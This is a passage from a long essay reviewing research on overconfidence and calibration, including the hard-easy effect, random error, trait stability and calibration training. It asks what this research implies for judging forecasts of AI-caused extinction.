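People were equally confident about both kinds of question but were right less often about the selected ones, just as the theory of cues predicts. The last row deals with Griffin and Tversky's objection by comparing samples that were equally hard. Selection still makes a difference of 5 points there, so difficulty can't explain the whole effect. But the other 5 points remain when the questions are random, although this figure comes from only 12 samples. (These are averages over people, and whether the same individuals are overconfident on every task is a separate matter.)

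An earlier review had found that random questions do not remove the hard-easy effect. *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment* (Juslin and two colleagues, 1997) examined 25 tasks with representative questions. It found almost no bias on most topics, but moderately more overconfidence on harder ones. The original theory of cues does not predict this, because people who know how often their cues work should be calibrated on hard topics as well as easy ones.

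### Random error

Random error in people's judgments can also make them look overconfident, even without trick questions. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) began with two kinds of experiment that seem to contradict each other. When researchers compare people's estimates with a known correct probability, the estimates usually look too cautious. When researchers group answers by stated confidence and count how many are right, people usually look overconfident. Erev and colleagues showed that random error could produce both results.

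Suppose someone's underlying confidence is perfectly calibrated, but they report it with random error. Each report is equally likely to be 20 points too low, correct, or 20 points too high. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, so a report that would fall below 50% becomes 50%, and one that would exceed 100% becomes 100%. The person answers the same number of questions at each level of underlying confidence.

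| Questions | Underlying confidence | Mean reported confidence | Share right | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% or 60% | 60% | 55% | 5 points overconfident |
| Medium | 70% or 80% | 75% | 75% | none |
| Easy | 90% or 100% | 90% | 95% | 5 points underconfident |

On a question that deserves 50%, this person reports 50%, 50% or 70%, because the scale starts at 50% and so cuts off downward errors but not upward ones. On easy questions, the top of the scale cuts off upward errors instead. The person therefore shows a hard-easy effect without having any bias.

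The example also reproduces the contradiction that Erev and colleagues started from. Of the answers that the person reports as certain, 92.5% are right, which looks like overconfidence. But on the questions where certainty would be justified, the person's average reported confidence is about 93%, which looks like underconfidence.

Luck in the scores can have the same effect as error in the reports. Juslin and colleagues imagine four groups who are all 75% confident and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. By chance, two groups score 80% on the test and two score 70%. The groups that scored 70% look 5 points overconfident, and the test looks harder for them, while the other groups look 5 points underconfident. This happens because the same score determines both how hard the test appears and how overconfident people appear.

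Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems, but only in 17 samples, all from their own laboratory. Before any correction, the trend across the 35 random samples implied overconfidence of 12 points on questions that people get right half the time and underconfidence of 14 points on questions they always get right. After both corrections, the figures for the 17 samples were 3 points and 6 points, and the remaining trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. Juslin and colleagues warn that applying one correction on top of the other may have caused errors to build up.

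If random error explains the pattern, we no longer need to suppose that people flatter themselves or ignore contrary evidence, but we still have a reason to discount extreme numbers. In the example, we should treat a reported 100% as only 92.5%, even though the person's underlying judgment is unbiased. The discount moves the report towards the person's average underlying confidence on this sort of question, which is 75% in the example but could be very different for another sort of question.

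### What the corrections leave

Some overconfidence seems to remain after correcting for random error. Budescu, Wallsten and a colleague made this correction to their data in 1997 and still reported overconfidence on hard questions.

Griffin and Tversky thought the cause was how people weigh evidence. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992) summarises their view that people focus on how strong evidence looks and think too little about how much weight it deserves. For instance, people are impressed by a warm letter of recommendation without considering enough whether its writer is credible. If so, people would be overconfident when evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is unremarkable but plentiful.

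Griffin and Tversky tested this with chance experiments, in which strength was the proportion in a sample and weight was the sample's size. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold 60% or 40% red balls, and we put each ball back after drawing it. The urn is 77% likely to be the mostly red one after three reds in three draws, and 84% likely after twelve reds in twenty. Someone who goes by the proportion of reds will be more confident after the three draws, although the twenty draws are better evidence.

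Arguments about AI and extinction may be more like the three draws. An argument can be very persuasive even when nobody knows how often arguments of that kind are right. If Griffin and Tversky are correct, people convinced by such an argument will tend to be too sure of its conclusion, whether that conclusion is extinction or survival. Juslin and colleagues reply that their corrected figures, if accurate, refute this account because they leave almost no hard-easy effect for it to explain.

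People make much larger errors when they give a range, as in the studies of 90% ranges that Moore and Healy cite, than when they choose between two answers. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman note that the same kinds of people can be fairly realistic when they judge probabilities. They suggest that people recall a small sample of similar cases and treat it as if it matched the whole population.

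Suppose someone estimating the length of a river remembers four comparable rivers and gives the range from the shortest to the longest. If the river being estimated is a random draw from the same population, it is equally likely to fall in any of the five positions in the order of length. Three of those positions are inside the range, so the range has a 60% chance of containing the right answer. Raising that chance to 90% would take 19 remembered rivers. A small sample does less harm to a probability judgment, because the share of the four rivers that are longer than 1,000 kilometres will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but will be right on average.

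Some of the error may also come from how researchers run the experiments. A commenter on the forum post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that most of these studies do not reward people for giving honest ranges.

A credence in extinction is a probability, not a range, so the results for ranges do not apply to it directly. Overconfidence in ranges can still affect it, because many forecasts of extinction depend on when AI will reach some level of ability. Someone whose range of dates is too narrow may be too sure that AI will reach that level before 2100, or too sure that it will not, and the error will affect their estimate of the risk.

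A credence in extinction can also fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, while most two-choice experiments use a scale from 50% to 100%. Juslin's 1997 review reports more overconfidence on the full scale. Random error is especially hard to tell apart from real overconfidence on that scale, because both make high numbers look too high and low numbers look too low.

### Whether extinction is a hard question

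If the theory of cues is right, people could be more overconfident about extinction than about a quiz. Someone might rely on the fact that earlier fears about new technologies did not come true. If this cue has been right for 99% of technologies, the person may be 99% sure that AI is safe. But people ask whether AI in particular will cause extinction because it seems different from other technologies, so the cue may be less reliable in this case. Someone who expects extinction because more capable species have often displaced less capable ones has a similar problem, since AI is not a species.

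This argument is limited because quiz writers can pick trick questions only if they know the answers. Nobody knows the answer about extinction, and a question about the future can be unusual without being a trick question. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss an experiment by the psychologists David Ronis and Frank Yates, in which people answered general-knowledge questions and also predicted the results of upcoming basketball games. The predictions were right less often than the answers, but people were less overconfident about them. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that nobody could have selected the games for their surprising results without being clairvoyant.

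We also can't infer that people are very overconfident about extinction from the fact that it seems a very hard question. In the two-choice experiments, a set of questions is hard if people got most, or nearly most, of them wrong, and researchers learn this only by marking the answers. When Juslin and colleagues arranged the same samples by how confident people were, overconfidence no longer rose or fell reliably. It stayed near zero for random questions and near 9 points for selected ones. Extinction seems difficult to many of the people who think about it, but we do not know how often judgments like theirs are right.

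Experimenters can sometimes set the difficulty of questions in advance. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study that did this with 11 language models and found the same hard-easy pattern. On the hardest version of one task, confidence was 34% and accuracy was 10%, while on the easiest version, confidence was 81% and accuracy was 92%. The difficulty could be set in advance because the task was to predict people's age at death and life tables gave the true probabilities, but we have no such table for extinction.

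So the experiments don't give us a figure for overconfidence about extinction. Overconfidence averaged about 1 point for random samples of quiz questions and 9 points for selected ones. Applying either figure to the extinction question would be arbitrary, because nobody drew that question from a defined population.

### Which way to correct

Even if we knew that people were overconfident about extinction, we would not know whether they put the risk too high or too low. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 95% and someone who gives it 0.1% could both be overconfident, and the laboratory finding gives neither of them a reason to think that the other is the one who is wrong.

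Tversky describes work with Varda Liberman that distinguishes two kinds of overconfidence. Generic overconfidence is being too sure of whichever outcome one thinks more likely. Specific overconfidence is giving too high a probability to one particular outcome, such as rain. People can show generic overconfidence without specific overconfidence. In the following made-up example, forecasters gave probabilities for 100 possible disasters.

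| Stated probability of disaster | Questions | Disasters that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

On average, these forecasters were 94% sure of the outcome they favoured, but they were right only 82% of the time, so they were overconfident by 12 points. Yet they also underestimated the risk of disaster, giving it an average probability of 22% when disasters happened 26% of the time. Most of the laboratory evidence measures the generic kind of overconfidence, which is being too sure of whichever outcome one favours. Finding out whether forecasts of AI-caused extinction are too high requires evidence of the specific kind, which is giving too high a probability to a particular outcome.

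How a forecast should be corrected also depends on the choice of midpoint. In a two-choice quiz, 50% is a natural midpoint, but someone who knows nothing about extinction has no comparable reason to give it a 50% chance. If random error is the problem, a forecast should move towards the forecaster's average underlying credence on similar questions, which might be 2% for rare disasters. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance would then have to lower that figure, but would have to raise it if the midpoint were 50%.

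## Laboratory experiments: whether the same people are overconfident across tasks

The quiz experiments might help us decide whose forecasts about extinction to trust, even though they don't measure overconfidence about extinction itself. If the people who are most overconfident on quizzes are also the most overconfident about everything else, we could give less weight to their confident forecasts of doom or safety. The critic who collected Eliezer Yudkowsky's past predictions relied on an assumption like this. It holds only if people keep roughly the same rank in overconfidence from one task to the next, even if the average changes.

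Psychologists test this by giving the same people two tasks and calculating the correlation between their overconfidence on each. The correlation is 1 if the results on one task predict the results on the other perfectly, and 0 if they don't help at all. To see what the values in between mean, pick two participants at random. If overconfidence follows a bell curve and the correlation is *r*, the person who was more overconfident on one task is also more overconfident on the other with probability

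½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This is 50% when the correlation is 0, 56% when it is .2, 67% when it is .5 and 80% when it is .8.

### Trivia, pennies and eyewitness memory

In older experiments, the correlation between people's overconfidence on one task and on another ranged from almost zero to about .5. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reported the highest correlations, which were between tests of factual knowledge, such as estimating life expectancy in different countries. On average, people were hardly overconfident when choosing between two answers but very overconfident when giving ranges. Even so, some people were consistently more overconfident than others.

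The correlations were lower when one of the tasks had little in common with a quiz. West and Stanovich (1997), in *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, gave 123 college students a knowledge test and a game of skill in which they slid pennies into a target zone. Before each round of the game, the students predicted how well they would do. They were overconfident on both tasks, but their overconfidence on one correlated only .07 to .24 with their overconfidence on the other. Students who kept overrating their aim after seeing their earlier results were more overconfident on the knowledge test than students who had corrected themselves, which was one sign of a more general tendency.

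Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, looked for a correlation because they wondered whether a trivia quiz could show how far to trust a witness's confidence. Jurors give a lot of weight to how confident a witness sounds, and often nobody can check whether the witness is right. Similarly, anyone who judges extinction forecasts by the forecasters' record on other subjects hopes that record shows how far to trust their confidence about extinction.

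In their first experiment, two strangers spent about 25 minutes in front of a psychology class, making announcements and handing out a quiz of 46 general-knowledge questions. Two to seven days later, 117 of the students answered 46 questions about what they had seen, such as the colour of a speaker's shirt. These students were overconfident by 16 points on the quiz and 19 points on the questions about the event. A second experiment, with 96 students, used a film clip and two sets of 50 questions that were about equally hard.

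| Correlation between quiz and eyewitness memory | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | .33 | .49 |
| Share right | .09 | .16 |
| Overconfidence | .34 | .17 |
| Discrimination | .16 | .24 |

The correlation for overconfidence was half as large in the second experiment. This may be partly because two thirds of the students had heard, just before the memory test, that they or people in general were overconfident. The warning lowered their confidence, which would have changed how the students ranked against one another.

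Bornstein and Zickafoose suggest giving witnesses a quiz, so that jurors can be more cautious about those who are grossly overconfident on it. But they concede that even a correlation of .34 accounts for only 12% of the variation in witnesses' overconfidence. Suppose overconfidence has a standard deviation of 12 points on both tasks, and one witness was 20 points more overconfident than average on the quiz. The best prediction is that this witness is about 7 points more overconfident than average about the event. That prediction would typically be off by 11.3 points, only slightly less than the 12 points for a juror who never saw the quiz results.

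### Consistent confidence, inconsistent judgment

In the table, people's average confidence was much more consistent between the two tasks than their accuracy. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, found something similar with general-knowledge questions and forecasts of basketball games. People who were more confident than others on one task were usually more confident on the other too, but the remaining components of good judgment were only weakly consistent.

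Larger sets of tests show the same thing. For *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) gave 520 US Air Force recruits eight tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, visualisation and abstract reasoning. They found a common confidence factor, meaning that recruits who were surer than others on one test tended to be surer on the rest. A second experiment, with 107 people, added perceptual tests and found this factor again. The paper describes a theory that people tend to express the same level of confidence however accurate they are.

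If that theory is right, someone who says 95% about most things will look overconfident on any task where they are right less than 95% of the time. We should then give less weight to this person's 95% on AI-caused extinction, because they would probably have given a high number anyway. But we can't tell from this habit whether they are wrong about extinction.

To decide whose opinion to prefer, we would want to know who is better at telling true claims from false ones. This ability, called discrimination, seems to carry over between tasks less well than confidence does. Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019), in *Does domain matter?*, tested people on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognising emotions. People who resisted overconfidence on one task tended to resist it on the others, but discrimination on one task did not reliably go with discrimination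 on another. Bornstein and Zickafoose found positive correlations for discrimination, but only of .16 and .24.

### Baseball, puzzles and weights

Psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a more thorough test in 2023 and 2024. They recruited baseball fans because people in a pilot survey had picked sports forecasting as the setting most likely to reveal consistently overconfident people. The 381 fans predicted the winners of ten upcoming games, solved ten visual puzzles with a piece of a pattern missing, and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess within ten pounds counted as right.

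After each task, the fans estimated their own score and the average score of all participants. They also estimated what percentage of participants would get each score from 0 to 10. The psychologists used these answers to calculate three errors. Overestimation was a fan's estimated score minus their actual score. Overplacement was how much a fan exaggerated their lead over the average. Overprecision was the degree to which a fan spread their percentages too narrowly over the possible scores.

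Average overestimation differed widely between the tasks. The fans overestimated their scores by about half a point out of ten on baseball and by 3.6 points on the weights, but slightly underestimated them on the puzzles. The average bias on one task would have been a poor guide to the average bias on another, even though the same people did all three.

The fans' rankings were not very consistent across tasks either. Overestimation correlated .22 between baseball and the puzzles, .15 between baseball and the weights, and not at all between the puzzles and the weights. Ten months later, the psychologists repeated the tasks with 138 of the same fans and added a task with blurred pictures. In a separate study, 135 football fans predicted ten games and, a week later, another ten.

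| | Average correlation across tasks, 2023 | Average correlation across tasks, 2024 | Football forecasts a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | .12 | .15 | .29 |
| Overplacement | .10 | .19 | .21 |
| Overprecision | .68 | .65 | .49 |

A correlation of .12 means that, of two people, the one who overestimated more on one task has a 54% chance of overestimating more on another. For overprecision, the chance is 74%. Moore and Healy had also found in their own quiz data that overprecision was far more consistent within individuals than the other two errors.

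The high figure for overprecision is weaker evidence than it looks. The psychologists calculated each person's overprecision by subtracting the spread in that person's answer from the true spread of the participants' scores. The true spread is the same for everyone, so differences between people depend only on how widely they spread their percentages, not on how accurate they were. On average, participants also spread their percentages too widely, so many of those ranked as most overprecise were actually underprecise, just less so than the others.

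Overprecision also correlated more strongly between different tasks on the same day (.68) than between two attempts at the same task a week or ten months apart (between .4 and .5). A lasting trait alone would not produce this pattern. Some of the same-day correlation probably comes from how people happened to use the answer sliders that day.

The baseball fans repeated three tasks after ten months. Their nine overconfidence scores (for three kinds of error on each task) correlated with their earlier scores at between .17 and .46. Over the same period, the correlation was .71 for a questionnaire on open-minded thinking and .73 for one on narcissism. The Berkeley psychologists conclude that overestimation and overplacement are too unstable to count as personality traits, and that overprecision is more plausibly a trait.

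That claim depends on whether different ways of measuring someone's certainty agree. The psychologists had another 242 people play a guessing game, estimate their own scores, and say how sure they were of the estimate in four ways: a seven-point scale, a bet of up to a dollar, a range they were 90% sure contained their score, and a percentage chance for every possible score. The average correlation between these answers was only .11. Simulated people who had consistent beliefs but answered just as noisily averaged .46, so noise alone can't explain the low correlation. When 163 basketball fans forecast the winning margin in a championship game, the average correlation between the same four measures was .20.

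The psychologists think that people put together an answer to suit each question rather than drawing on a settled set of probabilities. If AI forecasters do the same, their ranking by certainty could depend on whether they give a probability of extinction or a range of dates by which AI will reach some level of ability.

### How a weak correlation can hide a stable trait

Other psychologists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, agree that correlations between single measures are usually modest. But when they analysed many measures together, they found that people differed reliably in overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, and that these differences had a common core. This core overconfidence, as they call it, was stable over short and long periods and was also correlated with other traits, including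 narcissism and open-minded thinking.

These two sets of findings are compatible if single measures contain a lot of noise, and the baseball forecasts show how noisy they can be. The fans' scores on the ten games had a standard deviation of 1.55. If every fan had tossed a coin for every game, the standard deviation would have been √(10 × ½ × ½), or 1.58. The scores therefore differed about as much as they would by luck alone. A person's overestimation is their estimate minus their score, so luck that changes the score changes overestimation by the same amount. The variance of overestimation (the square of its standard deviation) was 4.93, and the variance of the scores was 2.40. About half of the variance in overestimation could therefore be luck, which no trait can predict.

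Psychologists correct for this with a formula from Charles Spearman. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not noise. If two measures have reliabilities *a* and *b*, and the correlation between them is *r*, then the correlation between the two things they measure is

*r* / √(*ab*).

Reliability can be estimated by testing people twice. Overestimation in the football forecasts correlated .29 over a week. If each of the Berkeley tasks has a reliability of .30, correcting for it raises the average correlation from .12 to .12/.30, or .40. (If the reliability were .50, the corrected correlation would be only .24.) A corrected correlation of .40 would be consistent with a common factor that accounts for 40% of the differences in people's true bias on each task, with the other 60% specific to the task.

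Averaging over many tasks also reduces noise. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average over *n* tasks is *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of .12, this is .29 for three tasks and .80 for thirty. So psychologists who give people enough tasks can reliably measure the core that the tasks share, even though any two tasks are only weakly correlated.

How well we can predict a forecaster's overconfidence depends on how much we know about them. Suppose that the corrected correlation is .40 and that we have measured two people's core overconfidence exactly. The more overconfident person has about a 72% chance of being the more biased on a new task of the same general kind. If we have only their results on a single ten-question task, the chance falls to 57%. A handful of someone's past predictions is more like the single task, especially if a critic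 chose them because they look bad. Predictions chosen that way have the same problem as a quiz full of trick questions.

A study of twins also suggests that overconfidence has a modest stable component. In *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, Tymula (2025) studied 1,120 twins and found that genetic differences accounted for about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% in overplacement. Most of the rest came from influences specific to each individual. Twin studies normally count measurement error among those influences, so a less noisy measure might have shown a larger genetic share.

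### Overconfidence when there is nothing to know

Although luck in the scores makes correlations too low, differences in ability can make them too high. Suppose two people each expect to get seven questions right on each of two tests, but one gets eight on both and the other gets five on both. The first looks consistently underconfident and the second consistently overconfident, even though they predicted the same scores and differ only in how good they are at the tests.

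Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to get around this with a task on which people have almost no idea how well they are doing. Ten blurred pictures each appear for a fraction of a second. After each one, people say which of two things it showed, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. At the end, they estimate how much better they did than chance. In the first two samples, people averaged about 5.9 out of 10, and those who gave high estimates did no better than those who gave low ones. Binnendyk and Pennycook argue that a high estimate must therefore come from a general tendency to think well of one's performance. People who gave high estimates were also more likely to believe in conspiracy theories and to claim familiarity with things that don't exist.

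The Berkeley psychologists added this task in 2024. Their 138 fans got 5.6 right on average but thought they had got 2.4, so they underestimated themselves on a task designed to detect overconfidence. The wording of the question may explain this. Binnendyk and Pennycook had noticed that most people answer zero when asked how many pictures they got right, forgetting that guesses alone would get about five, so they ask how far above chance people did instead. The two wordings would give completely different estimates of average bias, though either could still rank people by how highly they think of themselves.

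The two camps then ran an experiment together for *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, agreeing on the tests and registering their predictions before collecting data from 942 American adults. They invented several tasks on which performance is ostensibly random, so nobody had much reason to expect to do well. People who were confident on one of these tasks tended to be confident on the others. The pattern was clear in both the raw correlations and the statistical model of a common trait. They concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

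The Berkeley psychologists, who took part in this experiment, have since pointed to a weakness in it. It measured confidence only by asking for a probability on each item. Someone who likes high percentages will give them on every task, and this will look like a trait even if the same person would be cautious when placing a bet. Their own experiments give this objection some support, because different measures of certainty barely correlated. But those experiments mostly used a single answer per measure, which makes low correlations likely. Lawson and colleagues used several forms of overconfidence and chose tasks on which people's accuracy correlated as little as possible, and still found consistent differences between people.

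These experiments suggest that people differ consistently across tasks in how confident they are, and less consistently in how overconfident they are. The tasks with random performance resemble the extinction question in one way, since nobody doing them has good evidence of how well they are doing. But they measure people's opinion of their own performance. The closest equivalent in the dispute about AI is believing that one's own forecast is better than everyone else's, which people on either side may do.

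### Forecasting skill

The evidence for a stable ranking is much stronger when researchers rank people by forecast accuracy instead of overconfidence. Nobody can do well on accuracy scores such as the Brier score just by being cautious.

Large forecasting tournaments can identify accurate forecasters, but they take months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variance in how accurate people's forecasts are, across many kinds of event. This is a correlation of .87, which means that the person who does better on the test has an 83% chance of being the better forecaster of the two people compared. The quiz in Bornstein and Zickafoose's first experiment explained only 12% of the variance in overconfidence about the event.

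The test combines measures of reasoning with some real forecasting questions. The top 20% of people who took it were about as accurate as superforecasters, and two thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. People who were better at using base rates and at revising probabilities correctly in light of evidence made more accurate forecasts than others of similar general intelligence.

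This is the best evidence in this section for trusting good forecasters on new subjects. Anyone who prefers the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk to the experts' higher one is assuming that this kind of skill carries over. But the forecasts are short-range, because the researchers needed known outcomes to measure accuracy. The superforecasters earned their title in a tournament with questions about events a few weeks to several months ahead.

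The abilities behind forecasting skill may also help less with questions about extinction. Being good at using base rates helps when there is a base rate to use. For AI-caused extinction, a forecaster would first have to choose a reference class, and the test does not show that good forecasters choose one better than other people do. Revising probabilities correctly would still be useful, since people who disagree about extinction are often responding to the same news about AI. But two forecasters who start from very different probabilities can both revise correctly and still end up far apart.

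### How far the tested tasks reach

Together, the experiments compared factual quizzes with memory for a stranger's clothes, aiming pennies, solving visual puzzles, recognising emotions, doing calculations and forecasting sports. This range is wide enough to show that consistent confidence is not limited to trivia. But the researchers could score nearly all of these tasks immediately or within a few weeks. Most items were short and took little thought, whereas someone's view of AI and extinction may come from years of reading arguments. None of the tasks asked people to judge a long argument with no answer key, or to forecast anything decades away.

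Some evidence suggests that the rankings become less stable as the tasks become less alike. The older correlations were about .5 between tests of factual knowledge, .34 and .17 between trivia and eyewitness memory, and .07 to .24 between trivia and sliding pennies. In the Berkeley experiments, overestimation correlated .29 between two sets of football forecasts but only .12 across baseball, puzzles and weights. However, these experiments differed in their measures and number of questions, so noise could account for some of the decline. If the decline is real, we should expect quiz results to be an even weaker guide to who is overconfident about extinction, but we can't say how much weaker.

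The participants in most of these experiments were students, recruits or online volunteers, who vary a great deal in confidence and ability. People who publish forecasts about extinction may vary less. If nearly all of them are unusually confident, for instance, a quiz will be less useful for telling them apart than it is for students, because correlations shrink when the people in a group are similar.

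Knowing the outcome wouldn't let us determine whether these rankings carry over to extinction either. If AI had not caused extinction by 2100, everyone who gave it a 1% chance would score better than everyone who gave it 10%, whatever their reasons, because ranking people by accuracy on a single question is the same as ranking them by credence. If people who did well on quizzes had also given lower credences, we would see a correlation, but it could come from a general habit of giving low probabilities to disasters. To separate that habit from good judgment, researchers would need results on many questions of the same kind, including some on which the disaster happened.

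## Experiments and field studies: what feedback does, and what its absence implies

If people can learn to correct their overconfidence on ordinary questions, they might apply the same correction to their judgments about extinction. But the best-calibrated people psychologists have found all work or play in fields where they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody can learn that about extinction. We therefore need to know whether training on one kind of question improves judgments about another, and how confident people tend to be when they never find out the answers.

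### Weather forecasters and bridge players

*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) put these forecasters' average Brier score for next-day rain at 0.13. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* reports that American rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

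In bridge, before play begins, one side makes a contract to win a certain number of tricks. For a study published in 1987, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players how likely the contract was to succeed. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) list his experienced players, along with weather forecasters and racetrack bettors, as exceptions to the usual finding of poor calibration. All three groups get timely feedback.

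However, feedback doesn't make bridge players well calibrated about every part of the game. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) describes competitive players who predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were overconfident.

Daniel Kahneman, who researched biases, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of professionals, came from rival schools of psychology. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that an intuitive judgment should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

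Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on one day in ten will have about 110 of these forecasts to check after three years. That is enough to estimate, to within about 9 percentage points, how often it rains when they give that forecast. Someone who made one such forecast a year would need more than a century to learn as much.

Nobody has had a chance to learn the regularities of AI-caused extinction, if there are any, so a strong intuition about it deserves little trust. A weather forecaster with no skill can still be well calibrated by giving the local frequency of rain every day, but there is no agreed frequency to use for extinction.

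### Training on one task, testing on another

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, two of the psychologists who studied million-to-one odds, later tried to train people to be better calibrated. In *Training for calibration* (1980), they gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. The volunteers improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. They also did modestly better on several related tasks, but did not improve on two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern.

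These experiments were small. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects*, criticise the training research for relying on 12 acquaintances of the experimenters, and note that people who were well calibrated at the start did not improve. Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein, in *Enhancing Calibration*, found a similar limit on transfer when they studied how well people judge their understanding of a text. They found that feedback from a first test helped only when the second test drew on closely related knowledge and mental processes.

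In *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 15 of the people they had trained with 12 untrained people and 8 researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including themselves. The trained group had finished training three months to a year earlier. Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions about populations, distances and historical dates.

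| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Share of answers called certain | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share right when certain | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group was the best calibrated of the three. The researchers were all underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

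The last row measures whether people were more confident on easy questions than on hard ones by the right amount. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called half of the questions easy and half hard, based on how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were. They then calculated

(confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (share right on easy − share right on hard).

Someone who adjusted their confidence perfectly would score 1. At the trained group's score of 0.30, a person whose accuracy was 20 percentage points higher on easy questions than on hard ones would be only 6 points more confident on the easy ones. Training had made people less confident, but it had not made them better at telling when to be less confident.

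Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suspected that the trained group was "just lucky". They estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. For trained people, the figure was about 63%, close to the 67% they actually scored. On a much easier test, the trained group would have looked underconfident. So the right correction depends on how hard the questions are, which we don't know for questions about extinction.

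Just telling people the right answers may do even less. Pulford and Colman asked 150 students 20 Trivial Pursuit questions and told half the students the correct answer after each one. The feedback had no significant effect on overconfidence. Students who got hard questions were overconfident by 7.5 points, while those who got medium and easy questions were underconfident by 9.5 and 11.4 points. Twenty answers may be too few to learn from, since one wrong answer doesn't show whether 70% confidence was too high.

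### Seventy intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial calibration course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six general-knowledge tests. After each test, the analysts saw the right answers and how their accuracy compared with their confidence. They also learned two techniques:

- **The equivalent bet.** You imagine choosing between $1,000 if your answer is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to your stated confidence. If you prefer the wheel, you lower your confidence, and if you prefer to bet on your answer, you raise it. You stop when you have no preference.
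- **The premortem.** You assume that your answer is wrong, think of plausible reasons why, and then adjust it.

The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually within a few days. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities, and 20 questions asking for a range that the analyst was 90% sure contained a city's population.

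Averaged over the two tests, the analysts were 34 points overconfident on the ranges and 12 points underconfident on the true-or-false statements, though Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both. After the course, the analysts were much less overconfident on the ranges but more underconfident on the statements.

After the course, the analysts were still more than 12 points overconfident on one task and more than 12 points underconfident on the other. These errors almost cancelled out, so average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 points to 1, which makes the course look more successful than it was.

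Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not make them better at monitoring their own judgment. Better self-monitoring should have lowered their confidence where they had been too sure and raised it where they had been too cautious. If they are right, the course would make a perfectly calibrated person underconfident. The course's content may partly explain the result, because it covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and in the premortem people give only reasons why they might be wrong.

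Their other evidence is that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. The correlation between improvements on the two tasks was −.06 for the size of the error and −.10 for bias, although both tasks were about city populations. If the analysts had learned a general skill, these correlations should have been positive.

This second piece of evidence is weaker than the first. With only 20 questions of each kind, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of about 9 points in analysts' accuracy on the statements. The actual standard deviation was 11 or 12. Differences between two such scores are even noisier, and the noise could easily have hidden a real correlation between the gains. The experiment also had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. Still, chance differences between individuals can't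 easily explain why average confidence moved the wrong way on the true-or-false statements.

If Kelly and Mandel are right, someone who takes a calibration course will be less sure about extinction afterwards, whether or not they were too sure before. One of the two techniques, comparing a bet on your answer with a bet on a wheel, also fails for this question. Suppose you are 90% sure that humanity will survive the century, and both bets pay out at the end of it. A bet on survival pays in every future where anyone is alive to collect, while the wheel pays in only 90% of those futures. You would prefer the bet on survival at any stated confidence below 100%, so following the test would mean raising your confidence until you were certain.

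### Tournaments with regular feedback

The best evidence that training can improve forecasts on new subjects comes from the geopolitical tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Moore and colleagues analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years. The 344 questions were on topics such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election and whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope. Most closed within a year, and forecasters saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard that updated whenever a question closed.

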